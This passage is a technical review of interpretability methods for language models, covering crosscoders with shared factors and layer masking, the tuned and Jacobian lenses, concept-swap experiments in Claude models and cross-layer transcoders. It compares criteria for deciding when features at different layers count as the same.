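norm coherence = Σ_l N_l / max_l N_l

where N_l is the length of its decoder vector at layer l. Functional coherence concerns what it reads:

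functional coherence = Σ_l S_l / max_l S_l

S_l is the average fractional change in the latent's strength when zeros replace layer l's state at the crosscoder's input and the other layers stay unchanged. Both measures range from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to the number of layers, when all layers count equally.

In a crosscoder on eight layers, if zeroing one layer changes a latent's strength by 100% and zeroing any of the other seven changes it by 15%, the latent's functional coherence is (1.0 + 7 × 0.15) / 1.0 = 2.05. If all eight layers have the same effect, the functional coherence is 8, however large that effect is. A value near 2 can therefore come from two layers with equal effects and six with none, or from one layer with a large effect and seven with small ones.

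On the middle eight layers of Pythia-410M, a standard crosscoder had an average norm coherence of over 7 but a functional coherence of about 2. Its latents wrote to nearly every layer, but their activation strength came mostly from one or two layers.

Demou and colleagues propose two causes. A standard crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder matrices for each layer, and its reconstruction error is the sum of the errors at each layer, so nothing links a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at the next. Even if something did, the loss would not rise when a latent took all its information from a single layer.

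The rotation example shows why the loss doesn't depend on how a latent's reading is divided between the layers. The latent for a took half of its reading from each layer. If it took the whole reading from layer 5 instead, its strength on every token, its decoder vectors and the loss would all stay the same. Norm coherence is 2 in both cases, but functional coherence falls from 2 to 1.

Their remedy, the fmxcoder, changes both things. It computes every encoder weight from three small matrices,

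E[j, i, l] = trace(A_j B_i C_l)

where A_j belongs to coordinate j of the stream, B_i to latent i and C_l to layer l. The decoder has the same structure. A change to B_i alters latent i at every layer at once, and a change to C_l alters every latent at layer l. These are the shared factors.

The other change is layer masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero on each token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens are missing at least one layer. If a latent relies on a single layer, it stops firing whenever that layer is missing, which worsens the reconstruction of every layer it writes to, while a latent that draws equally on all eight layers only fires more weakly.

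On Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed at about 2 with either shared factors or masking alone, and roughly doubled with both. Demou and colleagues think that masking alone only adjusts weights at layers a latent already reads, and that shared factors let the latent extend to other layers.

They also tested how well a latent could detect a known property. For each of six tasks, including identifying the language of a text and the topic of a news story, they picked the single best latent and measured its F1 score. The averages were:

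| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared factors | Shared factors and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoders also had 25 to 50% lower reconstruction error than the standard crosscoders. A language model judge sorted latents into those that fire on a shared meaning and those that fire on a surface pattern such as punctuation. It classified 3 to 13 times as many latents as meaningful in the fmxcoders with masking as in the standard crosscoders. In the Gemma fmxcoder, latents for US states and cities or for verbs of advocacy had a functional coherence of about 7, while detectors of digits and closing braces scored 1.0. Norm coherence was between 5.5 and 7.4 for all of these latents, so it would not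 have distinguished the two groups.

The experiments cover only eight middle layers per model, one dictionary size and one training run per variant in the main results. Demou and colleagues also warn that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, is not always reliable at separating meaning from surface pattern.

### Does masking find cross-layer features or favour them?

Masking and the functional coherence test both set one layer's input to zero. An fmxcoder trained with masking has therefore been trained under the test's conditions, so we would expect some improvement whether or not its latents correspond better to features of the model. The size of the improvement also depends on the masking probability. On Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose steadily from about 2 to about 4 as that probability went from 0 to 10%, while cutting the number of parameters to an eighth had almost no effect. If each feature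 spanned a definite number of layers and masking only revealed that number, we would expect coherence to level off at some point, but it did not over this range.

The higher detection scores are inconclusive because they came with the shared factors. The variant with factors but no masking scored best on all four models, although factors alone had not raised functional coherence on Pythia-410M. Adding masking lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points. The judge's results compare only the full fmxcoder with the standard crosscoder, so they can't be used to separate the effects of factors and masking.

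Masking cannot add information to a layer. Reconstruction error barely rose as the masking probability increased, so the additional layers must have held usable signals about the same features. The most plausible explanation is that many features can be read from several layers, but standard crosscoder training does not encourage using more than one, whereas masking does. Masking probably also changes which features get a latent at all, because Demou and colleagues attribute the lower detection scores to a penalty on features confined to one layer.

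A low functional coherence is therefore poor evidence that a feature exists at only one layer. In the rotation example, a is equally present at layers 5 and 6 whichever layer the encoder reads. The same may be true of digits in Gemma, whose detector scored 1.0. A low score does make the crosscoder weaker evidence about firing. If a latent reads only layer 5, its strengths measure what happened at layer 5, and its decoder vector at layer 20 describes how the state at layer 20 tends to differ on the tokens where the latent fires. Nobody has checked whether anything at layer 20 fires on each of those tokens.

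One could check whether a latent fires the same way across layers by reading it from each layer separately and comparing the results. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar comparison between models. More than 1,000 of its shared latents fired about equally often in every model, but only about the first 100 fired in all models at once more than half the time. A latent can fire equally often in two layers or models, or have equally long decoder vectors in both, and still often fire on different tokens.

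### Features that merely occur together

Suppose a latent at layer 3 fires on closing quotation marks, and another at layer 15 fires where a verb such as "said" is likely to come next. In a collection of novels, the two would fire on almost the same tokens, but they represent different properties. Similarly, philosophers point out that having a heart is not the same as having kidneys, even if every creature with a heart also has kidneys. If two properties always coincide in the data, comparing when latents fire cannot distinguish them, and a crosscoder can represent both with one latent whose decoder vector points along one feature at layer 3 and along the other at layer 15.

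The overlap doesn't need to be complete. Suppose the crosscoder reads only the quotation-mark feature, and the verb feature fires 90% of the time that feature does, always with strength 1. Squared error is lowest when a decoder writes the average of what it has to rebuild. Ignoring the penalty and any other latents, the decoder vector at layer 15 will therefore have length 0.9 along the verb feature's direction. The latent's decoder lengths, 1 and 0.9, look like those of a single persistent feature.

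Limited space in the dictionary makes such mergers more likely. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows the effect in a single-layer SAE with one latent and two features, where one feature occurs only when the other does. The loss was lowest when the latent mixed the two features' directions, so it represented neither exactly. For crosscoders between models, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two places. If a latent lowers the loss overall, sharing it doubles the reduction, so training tends to give scarce latents to shared patterns. They believe latents are always scarce in dictionaries for real models. The same reasoning applies when the two places are layers, whether the shared pattern comes from one feature or from two that coincide.

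Defenders of the criterion can reply that crosscoders do separate features that rarely coincide. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial data in which features appeared together in two models with varying probability, and found that features with a low probability got a separate latent for each model. This happens because each latent has a single strength that drives both decoders. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tried a crosscoder that gives each unit a block of several numbers instead. Each decoder could use different numbers from the block, so the crosscoder often put a feature found only in one model and an unrelated feature of the other model into the same block. But the objection concerns features that nearly always fire at the same time, and a shared strength doesn't keep those separate.

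If two features fire together but might represent different things, researchers can test them on text where only one should fire. For example, a feature for quotation marks should fire on a quoted song title, but a feature that predicts a verb of speech need not. Adding more text of the same kind is unlikely to help. When Balcells and colleagues increased their sample from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the average correlation changed by only 0.00019. The test has to include unusual cases on purpose, which requires some idea of what the two features might represent.

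A defender could also accept that the two features count as one. If two properties always occur together in the model's inputs, perhaps only we distinguish them and the model does not. This is reasonable for properties that the model treats alike, but later layers may use the two features for different purposes, which firing alone doesn't show. The quotation-mark feature might help the model track whether a quotation is open, while the verb feature might raise the probability of "said".

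Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that two correlated latents could fire through unrelated mechanisms, but consider it more plausible that the earlier one causes the later one to fire. To test this, they sampled pairs at every level of similarity, set the earlier latent to zero, passed the altered state to the next layer and measured how much the later latent changed. The average effect grew with similarity on all their measures, though the relationship was weak. Highly correlated latents are therefore more likely to be causally connected, but a high correlation doesn't prove that any particular pair is. The test can also miss real connections, because if either of two earlier latents is enough to activate a later one, removing only one of them has no effect.

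## Same after translation between layers

Under the translation criterion, two directions in different layers belong to one feature if the network's map between those layers carries the first onto the second, as it does for *a* in the rotation example. On this view each layer has its own coordinates, so a layer-5 direction can be compared with a layer-20 direction only after a map has carried one into the other's space. Comparing cosines ignores how the network carries vectors between layers, and comparing firing ignores the vectors altogether.

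Whether two features count as the same then depends on the map used to translate between layers. Researchers have obtained this map in two ways, by training it to reproduce the model's output and by averaging derivatives of the model. Both kinds of map usually translate from each layer to the last one, not between arbitrary layers. A direction at layer 5 then matches one at layer 20 if their translations at the last layer agree. Exact agreement there is transitive, so this method avoids the chain problem that arises when comparing neighbouring layers.

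### A map fitted to the output

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in 2023 to repair the logit lens, and did so in two steps. First they gave each layer a constant vector b, to stand in for the average of the updates that the logit lens leaves out. Then they added a matrix A that changes the coordinates, to correct for the drift in the states' covariance. With one A and one b for each layer l, the tuned lens is

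TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

Each pair is called a translator. The model's weights stay fixed while the translators are trained. Each translator starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and is trained to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the lens's distribution over the next token and the model's actual output distribution. Because the target is the model's output rather than the token that actually came next, a translator is not rewarded for learning facts about language that the model never learned.

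In the GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions before layer 21, where the logit lens had given none. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the text) was lower than the logit lens's at every layer and fell with depth. The predictions converged fairly smoothly on the final output. Each translator is trained separately, so nothing in the training forces the earlier layers to approach the output step by step, though predictions near the last layer should be close to it because the translators there have almost nothing to change.

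The coordinates seem to change gradually from layer to layer. When Belrose and colleagues applied each of Pythia 12B's translators to other layers' states, the loss rose only modestly at nearby layers. The increase was larger when the two layers' covariances were less similar, with a rank correlation of -0.78 between the increase and the similarity.

A fitted map can exploit statistical patterns that the model doesn't use, so "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. The test finds the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. (Removing a direction means replacing the state's component along it with that component's average.) It then removes the same directions from the model's real states and runs the remaining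 layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered much to the lens but little to the model.

A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions at each layer with those from another text. It then compared the resulting shifts in the lens's output and the model's output. The shifts agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

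These tests rule out a lens that relies on directions the model ignores, but they do not show that translation preserves what a feature represents. If a state contains "France" and later layers turn it into "Paris", removing the "France" direction will change both the model's output and the output of a lens that has learned to output "Paris".

### A map built from derivatives

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, whose map comes from the model's own response to small changes. For each layer l, the method works as follows:

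1. Run the model on a prompt and pick a token position t.
2. Compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change to the state at layer l and position t would shift the final state, both at t and at every later position t′.
3. Average these matrices over positions and over about a thousand prompts. The result is J_l.
4. To read a state h, multiply it by J_l, normalise the product and apply the unembedding.

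In symbols, with W for the unembedding and softmax for the step that turns scores into probabilities,

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], and lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J_l h))

The average runs over later positions as well as the current one, so a high-ranking token is one that the state disposes the model to write at some point, not necessarily next. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the researchers took derivatives only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

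Averaging the Jacobian over prompts separates a vector's general effect from its effect in a particular prompt. Suppose that in questions about capitals, strengthening "France" by one unit raises the score of "Paris" by 1 and does not change the score of "France". Suppose also that these questions make up 5% of contexts, and that in another 30% the same change raises the score of "France" by 1. The average effect is then 0.05 on "Paris" and 0.3 on "France", so the vector would get the label "Paris" from a capital question's Jacobian but "France" from the averaged one.

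Each token also gets a direction of its own at every layer. If the output reads a token along the vector u, the lens at layer l reads it along v = uJ_l. In the rotation example, with layer 6 as the last layer, J at layer 5 is the rotation matrix, whose rows are (0.6, -0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The output reads a's token along (0.6, 0.8), so the token's layer-5 vector is

(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8, 0.6 × (-0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6) = (1, 0)

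This is a's own direction at layer 5. The same calculation for b's token gives (0, 1). When only b is active, with strength 3, the lens now gives a's token a score of 0 and b's token a score of 3. The logit lens had ranked a's token first.

Setting J_l to the identity matrix turns the readout into softmax(W norm(h)). This is the logit lens, the special case in which no translation between layers is needed.

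The vector v is a direction for reading, because its dot product with the state gives the token's score. The translation criterion instead carries a direction forward through J. The two operations agree in the rotation example because a rotation preserves angles, but they differ for a J that does not. If J has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), a token read at the output along (1, 0) has the vector (1, 1) at the earlier layer. J carries that vector forward to (2, 1), which also has a component along (0, 1), so adding a token's vector to a state can raise the scores of other tokens. The study uses the same vectors for reading and writing, which is an approximation unless J is close to a rotation, possibly with some overall scaling.

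### Three blocks of layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the token vectors at 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. For each layer, the researchers tabulated the similarity between every pair of token vectors, then compared these tables between layers using centred kernel alignment. The layers fall into three blocks: an early one covering about the first third of the model, a long middle one from about layer 38 to layer 92, and a short late one. Sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and in some models the change is more gradual.

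This measure compares how vectors are arranged relative to one another, regardless of the directions they point in. In the rotation example, the vectors for a and b are perpendicular at both layers, so the two tables are identical and the alignment is perfect, even though each vector has a cosine of only 0.6 with its counterpart at the earlier layer. Layers in the same block share an arrangement of token vectors, but the whole arrangement may have rotated between layers.

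The same study also shows that the directions change. The cosine between a token's Jacobian-lens vector at a given layer and its fixed logit-lens vector measures how close the token's direction at that layer is to its direction at the output. Averaged over the vocabulary, this cosine is near zero for the first third of the model. It climbs to about 0.7 between layers 38 and 58 and approaches 1 in the last few layers. With a threshold of 0.7, the direction criterion would match a token's vector with its final form only from about layer 58, about 20 layers after the middle block begins.

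The lens's readouts also differ between blocks. In the early block, they are mostly noise. In the middle block, they often name concepts that appear neither in the text nor in the next token. When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the token for 21 reaches the top of the readout at around layer 71, and the token for 42 does so about eight layers later. The answer, 49, reaches the top only in the final layers. In the late block, the readouts switch to what the model is about to write.

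### Swapping one concept for another

If a token's vectors at different layers stand for one concept, then exchanging them for another token's vectors should make the model reason about the other concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with a swap. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors of the source and target tokens at some layer. Then

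c = V⁺h, and h_new = h + V(σ(c) - c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c holds the coefficients that best approximate the state as a combination of the two vectors, and σ swaps the two coefficients. The part of the state outside the plane of the two vectors is unchanged.

In the rotation example, a state with 3 units of a at layer 5 is (3, 0). Swapping a and b using the layer-5 vectors gives (0, 3), and layer 6 then correctly produces 3 units of b. The same swap at layer 5 using the output's vectors, (0.6, 0.8) and (-0.8, 0.6), would give (-2.88, -0.84), a negative amount of both features.

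One of the prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The prompt names neither animal, but swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the answer that fits the new intermediate step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the model need not have reasoned from the animal. The researchers checked this by swapping the intermediates and the answers separately at different depths. If the intermediate's vector worked only because it contained part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%.

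Another experiment tested the same swap on many questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" in a band of middle layers changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps made the correct new answer the model's top prediction, and 101 did so at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps failed mostly where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, so the model may represent small numbers along directions that the lens's vectors miss.

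A successful swap is better evidence of sameness than a matching readout because it means that later layers treat the inserted vectors as China, whichever fact about China they use. But the experiment changes a whole band of layers at once, so it could succeed even if the vectors at only a few of those layers produced the effect. It also does not show that "China" at one layer causes "China" at the next.

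Evidence also suggests that a concept's vectors have different effects at different depths. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that hint at a concept, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. When they removed it at layers 38 to 54, the model could still name France, but it failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. The lens gives both vectors the same label, but the earlier one helps the model avoid the word, while the later one helps the model say it.

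### What each lens treats as the same

With the tuned lens, two directions are the same if they predict the same output, while with the Jacobian lens, they are the same if a small change along either has the same average effect on what the model writes. The two lenses give different results when the model has to compute an intermediate step to reach its answer.

On a question that the model answers with "red" after the intermediate step "Mars", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments below layer 58. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says the tuned lens skips ahead because it learns which kind of token the answer will be and outputs the most likely one, which hides the intermediate steps.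 Using the tuned lens to find where "red" originates would therefore point to a layer that is much too early.

On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens recovered that concept best on every set, and the tuned lens did worse than both the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. The test put the tuned lens at somewhat of a disadvantage, because every intermediate concept differed from the output that the tuned lens learns to predict. The ranking reversed when the lenses were scored on agreement with the model's next token. The tuned lens was then best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network.

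The interventions are a fairer comparison of the lenses. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate result changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also succeeded substantially more often on all three model sizes. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They say the tuned lens reveals what a model is likely to predict, while the Jacobian lens comes closer to what it is computing.

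### Could a flexible enough map match anything?

One objection to comparing features after translation is that the translation itself may create the match. In a stream with d dimensions, a linear map can send any d independent directions to any d targets. A linear map fitted to 1,000 pairs of directions in a 4,000-dimensional stream will therefore fit perfectly, even if the pairs are random.

Allowing nonlinear maps makes the problem worse. The model computes every later state from the input tokens, so a powerful enough map that reads all positions could rebuild any feature of layer 20 from the token vectors at layer 0. By that standard, every feature would be present from the start, so calling a feature persistent would be meaningless.

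Requiring the map to be linear and testing it on new data rules out the crudest false matches. Belrose and colleagues fitted each translator to about 65 million tokens and evaluated it on 16.4 million others, so their results do not come from memorised pairs. But a map that turns "France" into "Paris" may work just as well on new text, because the two are really correlated. Testing on new data can therefore expose a coincidence, but it cannot show whether the map preserved a feature or replaced it with its usual consequence.

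In practice, the tuned lens may use less of its freedom than the objection implies. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its token vectors had a cosine of around 0.9 with those of the logit lens, so its matrix had almost no effect. Its better predictions there came from the constant b, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the state the lens was meant to translate.

The Jacobian lens avoids the simple form of the objection because J isn't fitted to a set of pairs. It also distinguishes cases that a fitted map treats as the same. In the rewired version of the rotation example, layer 6 deletes a and copies it back from an earlier token, so a small change to a at the token's own position is lost. The derivative at that position takes (1, 0) to (0, 0), while a fitted map is still the rotation. A derivative from the earlier token to the later one would still be nonzero,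 because the copy came from the earlier token.

The two kinds of map can coincide, however. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when they do. Let f(h) be the final state that follows from h, averaged over the current and later positions. The linear map that best fits f in the least-squares sense is

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The averaged Jacobian looks like a different object, because it averages local slopes. Integration by parts, though, turns an average of slopes into an average over the values of f:

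E[J_f(h)] = -E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], with s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

where p is the probability density of the states. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean μ and covariance Σ, then s(h) = -Σ⁻¹(h - μ). Substituting this gives

E[J_f(h)] = E[f(h)(h - μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹ = W*

So with Gaussian states, the averaged Jacobian is exactly the best linear fit, even if f is strongly curved.

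The function f(h) = h³ shows both the result and its limits in one dimension. If h follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope is 3, and so is the slope of the best-fitting line. If h instead falls in two tight clusters near -1 and 1, the average slope is still about 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1. The second case may be closer to real states, at least along the direction of a sparse feature, which is off for most tokens and clearly on for a few.

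The proof also treats the final state as a function of h alone. This is false in the rewired network, where part of the final state comes from another token that is only correlated with h. The fitted map captures this correlation, but the derivative does not. Yan and colleagues' result therefore weakens the claim that derivatives give an entirely different kind of translation, but it doesn't apply where the difference matters most for persistence.

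### What an average leaves out

Averaging makes the Jacobian lens less sensitive to the peculiarities of single prompts, but it can also hide real effects. If a feature raises the score of "not" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The lens would not show "not" for this feature in any context, even though the feature changes that word's score in every one.

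Composing averaged maps can also give the wrong result. Suppose that in half of all contexts layer 6 doubles a feature and layer 7 deletes it, and in the other half layer 6 deletes it and layer 7 would double anything left. Each layer multiplies the feature by 1 on average, so composing the two averages leaves it unchanged, even though it never survives both layers. A direct map from before layer 6 to after layer 7 would give the correct average, 0, which is one reason to prefer a single map to the endpoint over a series of shorter ones.

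The choice of what to average also affects the readout. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position in Qwen3-8B influences each later one, and found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total influence. When they kept only the strongest 20% of pairs, the lens ranked the intermediate concept in its top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position across six tasks, up from 18.7. Keeping only 1% lowered the average to 16.5. The gain was uneven, with no improvement on multi-step questions, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress. Still, a token's vector at a given layer is evidently not uniquely defined, since it depends partly on which pairs the researcher includes.

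Some features have no single matching token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a tokenizer may split into several pieces. A reader who sees only "photo" in the lens cannot tell which word it belongs to. This limits the readout rather than the translation, since J can carry any direction forward, whether or not a token matches it. But the last layer may contain only the feature's contribution to the choice of words. If a feature is used at layer 10 and then disappears, that contribution is all that is left to compare at the last layer.

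*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a remedy called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, the researchers averaged the model's states just before the word was due, subtracted the average for all the words and corrected for how the states vary. These vectors worked about equally well for words of any length, while the Jacobian lens got worse as words got longer. For example, the template lens finds "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens shows only "black". But the template lens is fitted to upcoming words, and it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

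Token vectors capture only a small part of what a layer holds. The researchers took the state from which the model begins to answer a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average state for other concepts. Token vectors accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the difference. Yet this small part had the most influence on what the model named. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the other 93% was swapped instead.

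The remaining part also affects the model's output, as an experiment with Spanish texts shows. Swapping the "Spanish" vector for "French" made the model identify the text as French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. When asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have had another representation of the language, which the swap left untouched. Translation to the output tracks the version of a feature that the model can put into words, and another version with the same content may persist or vanish without showing up in the lens.

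### Why the early layers give no readout

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all fail to give a meaningful readout in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The cause may lie in the model or in the lenses, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not settle which. All three lenses apply a linear map and the same unembedding, so their shared failure is weak evidence about the model.

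In one measurement that needs no lens, the researchers replaced a country's name in an ordinary sentence with a mixture of two countries' token vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 on, it stayed close to one country until the mixture crossed a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. Something in the model itself therefore changes at roughly the depth where the readouts begin.

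The smooth response shows that the early layers carry information about the country, but in a graded form. With an unmixed name, the country's token appeared in the lens's readout after just a few layers. The early layers seem to lack the kind of concept that the model has to infer.

Yan and colleagues attribute the failure in early layers to the lens. A linear map cannot reproduce the nonlinear part of what the later layers compute, and when the states are not Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian is not even the best linear map. In Qwen3-8B, both errors, measured separately, were largest far from the output and shrank towards it. The total error they report is hard to interpret because it adds an error in the predicted states to an error in the entries of a matrix.

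Both explanations are probably right to some extent. The model itself changes abruptly near layer 38, and the lens is also less accurate at layers farther from the output. So if the lens first shows a concept at layer 38, the feature exists by then and may have existed earlier. Finding the layer where it first appears would require a method that does not have to translate all the way to the last layer.

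## Same causal line, same feature

Under the causal criterion, a feature at layer 20 is the same as one at layer 5 if it is present because the earlier one was and no new computation comes between them. The rewired rotation example fails the first condition, because *a* appears at layer 6 at full strength whether or not a researcher deletes it at layer 5.

The criterion needs the second condition because one feature often causes a different one. When a model names the capital of France, "France" at a middle layer helps cause "Paris" at a later one, but the layers in between have combined "France" with the request for a capital. If a layer only rotates a feature or changes its strength, the later value depends only on the earlier one. One way to distinguish these cases is to check whether any other feature affects the result.

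### From thirteen nodes to three

A circuit that Lindsey and colleagues imagined in 2024 illustrates this idea. They drew it once with 13 nodes and once with three. In the larger drawing, ten arrows only connect a feature to itself, and the other four show how the MLPs in two layers combine the first two features into the third. If we count each feature once, only two arrows remain.

A dictionary can produce the small diagram automatically only if each latent has a single layer of origin and can write to later layers. Suppose latent j reads the stream at layer 1, and its contribution at layer 10 activates latent i. A researcher can then trace i back to j at layer 1 without following a separate copy of j through every layer in between.

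### The cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Lindsey and colleagues tried a cross-layer version in preliminary experiments, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a full method on it. Each latent of a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, has one encoder and many decoders:

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l), and ŷ_l = Σ_{k≤l} D_{k→l} a_k

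Here x_l is the state of the residual stream at layer l, a_l lists the strengths of that layer's latents, and ŷ_l is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU passes on a value above a learned threshold and replaces anything lower with zero. Training minimises

Σ_l ‖ŷ_l − y_l‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_l,i‖ a_l,i)

where y_l is the real MLP output and d_l,i is a single long vector made by joining all of a latent's decoder vectors end to end. The tanh function rises almost in proportion for small values and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting active latents.

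Unlike a crosscoder, a CLT reconstructs only what the MLPs add to the residual stream. If later layers leave a latent's vector unchanged, the latent therefore needs no decoders at those layers. A decoder vector at layer 12 means that the MLP at layer 12 writes something whenever the latent is active. That MLP might be strengthening the feature, changing its direction, erasing it or computing something else from it.

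Users of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) often assume that a latent continues the same feature across layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) says the design lets users tell new features from ones that earlier layers have passed on, and Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, say it reflects the intuition that features persist across layers while changing form. But training does not test whether a latent causes the later outputs it predicts. A latent cannot read later layers, so it never comes after those outputs. However, the CLT learns from recorded activations, so a latent at layer 5 may predict an MLP output at layer 20 only because the two are correlated.

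### What circuit tracing found

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 active latents per token. For Haiku, the figures were 21.7% and 235. Some latents wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote to every layer up to the last, and most fell in between.

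Reach can also depend on the kind of token. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) found that in a 12-layer image model, each layer's own latents explain most of its MLP output for tokens that represent image patches. Latents from many earlier layers contribute for the token that summarises the whole image.

As a first check, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the CLT and left attention in place. The modified model's top token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude the easiest cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that matching outputs is a behavioural test, which two different mechanisms can pass equally well.

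For a single prompt, the researchers can make the outputs match exactly by adding back the CLT's errors as constants and holding the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. Each latent's input is then a weighted sum of the strengths of earlier latents. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences. The table compares graphs from a CLT with graphs from per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer. The CLT and the set of per-layer transcoders each had 10 million latents.

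| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through latents rather than starting at an error term. Completeness also gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to important nodes, so the CLT's advantage is mostly in unbroken paths. Other groups have since found a smaller gap. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B in which CLTs generally did better, even with equal numbers of parameters, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. One open question the replicators list is what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the model.

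The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" illustrates how a CLT shortens paths. The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduces this path to latents at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues call the repeated activation amplification, and the growth of the residual stream may explain why models need it. In many models the stream's norm grows exponentially with depth, so normalisation shrinks older contributions. If the norm grows by 10% per layer, a vector that no later layer reinforces has only about 15% of its original effect after 20 layers. A feature may thus need to be written repeatedly just to stay readable. Under the causal criterion it is still one feature, because each new contribution depends on the earlier ones.

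In the per-layer graph for the same example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in turn. The CLT's graph leaves out this loop. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the loop also exists in the model, the CLT is "mechanistically unfaithful" here.

### Testing the causal claims

The perturbation tests address causes more directly. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues deleted each latent in the graph in turn and measured the effect on later latents in the original model. Effect size had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. They also made the same small changes in the original model and in the prompt-specific replacement. The resulting shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the mismatch grew considerably with each further layer. The evidence is therefore weakest for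 long-range claims, such as the claim that a feature spans 15 layers.

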